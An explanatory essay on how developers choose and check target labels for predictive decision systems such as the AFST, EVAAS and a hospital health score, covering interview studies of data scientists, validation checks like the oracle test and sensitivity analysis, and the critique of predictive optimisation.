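For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about past projects and a hypothetical one. The interviewees started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They rarely designed a measure first and then collected data for it.

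The model builders wanted a target to be valid, but also easy to predict, simple, cheap and usable elsewhere. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. They were more flexible about validity, which no single number measures, and they tolerated more flaws when they thought the stakes were lower.

One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes first chose a cardiovascular condition as the outcome. That condition was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. But some of those biomarkers were close to the definition of the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real signal. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

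Colleagues' expectations also lead model builders towards simple targets. An analyst at an education company tried to measure students' engagement by combining several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results contradicted their beliefs about new features, and the analyst found it easier to defend a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". Another interviewee proposed predicting whether students' average college grade would exceed a threshold, because other teams had used that target for admissions.

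Some interviewees were much stricter. One team built a model that accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The team abandoned the project because it had planned to use the model on everyone who came to a general clinic. The model's accuracy had not revealed this selective labels problem.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an earlier field study, followed one target as it changed. One of the researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the company's businesses sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

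The staff agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone the dealer would finance. But few dealers told the company whom they had financed, so the staff used credit scores instead, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the staff tried to predict who was above 500. Many people were in ranges such as 476 to 525, which include scores above and below 500. The models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

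Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but by the end the target was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for quality. A business analyst told Passi and Barocas that the failure occurred because low credit scores are hard to tell apart, and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining quality. From the start, the definition had also left out the borrower's interest in an affordable loan.

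These studies help explain why spending was an appealing label for the health score. Insurance claims already record spending in dollars, and the industry compared products by how well they predicted it. A company that switched to predicting chronic conditions would have done worse on that comparison. But none of the studies observed the people who built the health score, EVAAS or the AFST. The AFST's developers eventually dropped one convenient label, re-referral.

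### Ways to check a target

The data scientists in the interviews checked their targets, mostly informally. One compared the rate of a disease in diagnosis codes with its known prevalence. Another asked former teachers to explain why each student's essay had received its mark. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes more formal reflection. Developers would answer questions, drawn from validity theory, about whether a predictive task is legitimate, and document their answers.

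*Ground(less) Truth* recommends several more specific checks. Each could have revealed something about at least one of the three systems.

#### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues proposed the oracle test in their paper on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Developers imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask which objections remain, because more accurate prediction cannot resolve those.

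If Houston had known exactly how much each teacher raised test results, several complaints about EVAAS would have disappeared, such as the swings from year to year and the penalty for teaching pupils who make slower progress for unrecorded reasons. But a teacher who improved pupils' attendance and effort without raising their test results would still have received a low score, and one who spent the year on test preparation could still have received a high one. The district also would not have known whether it could hire anyone better.

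The answer depends on what the oracle predicts. If it predicts the score that SAS's software will produce, rather than the teacher's true effect on test results, all those complaints remain, because the score includes the software's errors.

The test needs no data, only people who know the work well enough to think of objections, which in Houston would have included teachers. It cannot measure how serious an objection is, and it misses any problem that nobody thinks of. The researchers who modelled pneumonia deaths might never have thought about intensive care for asthma patients if a readable rule had not prompted them. The test also ignores prediction errors, so a tool could pass it and still be too inaccurate to use.

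#### Scoring the model against other outcomes

Developers can also train a model on one recorded outcome and test it on other outcomes that experts consider signs of the same thing. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation. If the model predicts them all well, its label is more credible. The model should also predict unrelated outcomes poorly, so the AFST's developers tested theirs on cancer.

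Allegheny County's records include several candidate outcomes, such as confirmed allegations, services offered to the family and injuries treated in hospital. De-Arteaga and colleagues used two of these to show that a model trained to predict the removal of children from their homes was comparatively poor at identifying families the county later helped.

This check requires several outcomes for the same people, preferably recorded by different institutions. It misses any fault that the outcomes share. For example, if the county investigates one neighbourhood more closely than another, that neighbourhood will probably have more confirmed allegations, services and removals. A model that exaggerates the danger to children there will then do well on all three outcomes.

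#### Comparing groups at equal scores

An average result can hide differences between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared how sick Black and White patients with the same health score actually were. This comparison requires each person's score and group, and a measure of the target that does not come from the label. The hospital had all of these, including blood test results as a measure of illness.

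The comparison can mislead if the outside measure has the same fault as the label. Model builders can judge this risk by calculating how large the fault would have to be to explain the result. At the hospital's cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients had 3.8. If both groups were equally ill, doctors would have to have recorded White patients' conditions only 79 percent as completely as Black patients' (3.8/4.8). Barriers to care probably make Black patients' records less complete, not more, so a difference in recording is unlikely to explain the gap.

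The check also covers only the groups that someone decides to compare. If the score underestimated the needs of everyone who lived far from a clinic, a comparison by race would reveal the problem only to the extent that Black and White patients lived at different distances.

#### Sensitivity analysis

The 79 percent calculation is a simple sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes a range of possible errors and calculates how large they must be to overturn a conclusion. Researchers have traditionally used the technique to find how much hidden confounding would invalidate an estimated effect. Guerdan and colleagues credit Fogliato and colleagues with a version for calculating how much label error would invalidate a finding about fairness.

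This kind of check is most useful where no outside measure exists. Suppose that 12 percent of both Black and white children with a certain AFST score go into foster care, so the score appears to mean the same thing for both groups. Assume the authorities remove only children in serious danger, but miss some of them. If they remove 60 percent of the endangered children in each group, then 20 percent of the children with that score in each group are in danger. If they remove 60 percent of the endangered Black children but 40 percent of the endangered white children, then 20 percent of Black children and 30 percent of white children with that score are in danger.

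A ratio of 60 to 40 is plausible, since Baron and colleagues estimated a disparity of that size among investigated children in Michigan. So a finding that the AFST's scores are equally accurate for both groups would be fragile if it relied on removals alone.

Analysts can do this calculation without a record of the true outcome, but they need a believable range of errors from another source. They will miss any kind of error they leave out. The example ignores removals of children who were in no danger, and it assumes that the errors depend on race when they may depend on poverty.

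All these checks also assume that people agree on the target, which Allegheny County's hotline workers and the AFST's developers did not.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think that even a well-chosen target would not justify systems like these. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The AFST and Optum's Impact Pro are among their eight case studies. Value-added scores fall outside the definition because they estimate what a teacher has already done.

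Wang and colleagues count the mismatch between target and purpose as one of seven recurring flaws:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded target may differ from what the organisation cares about.
- The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict at all.
- A model may work less well for some groups, and statistical corrections leave the causes in place.
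- People often have no practical way to challenge a score.
- People may change their behaviour in response to the system.

A software fault gave some Allegheny County families the wrong score, and they had no way to find out. Wang and colleagues also cite Eubanks's finding that families who feel the authorities are watching them may withdraw from people who could help.

Developers usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues argue that a system that exercises power over people must at least keep those promises to be legitimate. Each flaw undermines one or more of the promises. Because the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building and using a model, a redesign is unlikely to remove them all. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. They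 called these systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, and wrote in the abstract of the version published in 2024 that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and selected eight with serious consequences. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight, but the strength of that evidence varies. For Velogica, a life insurance score, it is partial or circumstantial on all seven points. For the AFST, the evidence that children's outcomes are hard to predict comes from research on a different group of children. They also cite the 20-point racial gap that Cheng and colleagues calculated for the AFST score alone, though the county never made decisions from the score alone.

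Wang and colleagues accept that nearly every system has some mismatch between its target and its purpose, so finding one does not show how much harm it does or distinguish a good system from a bad one. They also apply a lower standard when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

The objection is more persuasive as a warning against relying only on a better label. Even if the audited hospital had switched from predicting costs to predicting chronic conditions, patients passed over because of their score would have had little chance to contest it.

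### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders of predictive models reply that it is fair to compare them with people who decide without one. Wang and colleagues themselves set out the argument that human judgement is costly, often biased, and inconsistent from one person to the next. A caseworker or doctor may also never state the goal of a decision, whereas a model's developers have to specify a target, which others can then criticise.

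One of their own examples shows why the comparison matters. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested using predicted deaths to decide which older Americans should have hip or knee replacements, because a patient who dies within a year of surgery gains little from it. They estimated that operating on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest 10 percent would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

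Wang and colleagues object that about four in five of the postponements would rest on a wrong prediction. But surgeons already decide who gets an operation, and the operations postponed for risky patients would go to other eligible patients. The error rate therefore does not settle whether patients as a whole would be better off. That depends on how much pain and disability each operation would relieve, which death records do not measure.

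Comparing people with a model also requires an outcome the model was not trained to predict, such as the hospital visits in the Colorado trial. That trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, which is closer to a county's actual choice than comparing workers with a model.

An organisation could also replace its model with simple published categories, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The United States used such categories for early COVID-19 vaccines, giving priority to groups such as health workers and older people, and the public could understand and argue about them. Another option is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A hospital could draw lots among patients with at least four chronic conditions. But that rule would overlook patients whose conditions no doctor had diagnosed, so the measure of need can be biased even without a model.

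The critics accept part of the reply. They think a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. The remaining dispute is largely about who must supply the evidence and when. Allegheny County used the AFST for more than two years before publishing an independent evaluation, whereas researchers in Colorado tested a similar tool in a randomised trial while workers were using it.
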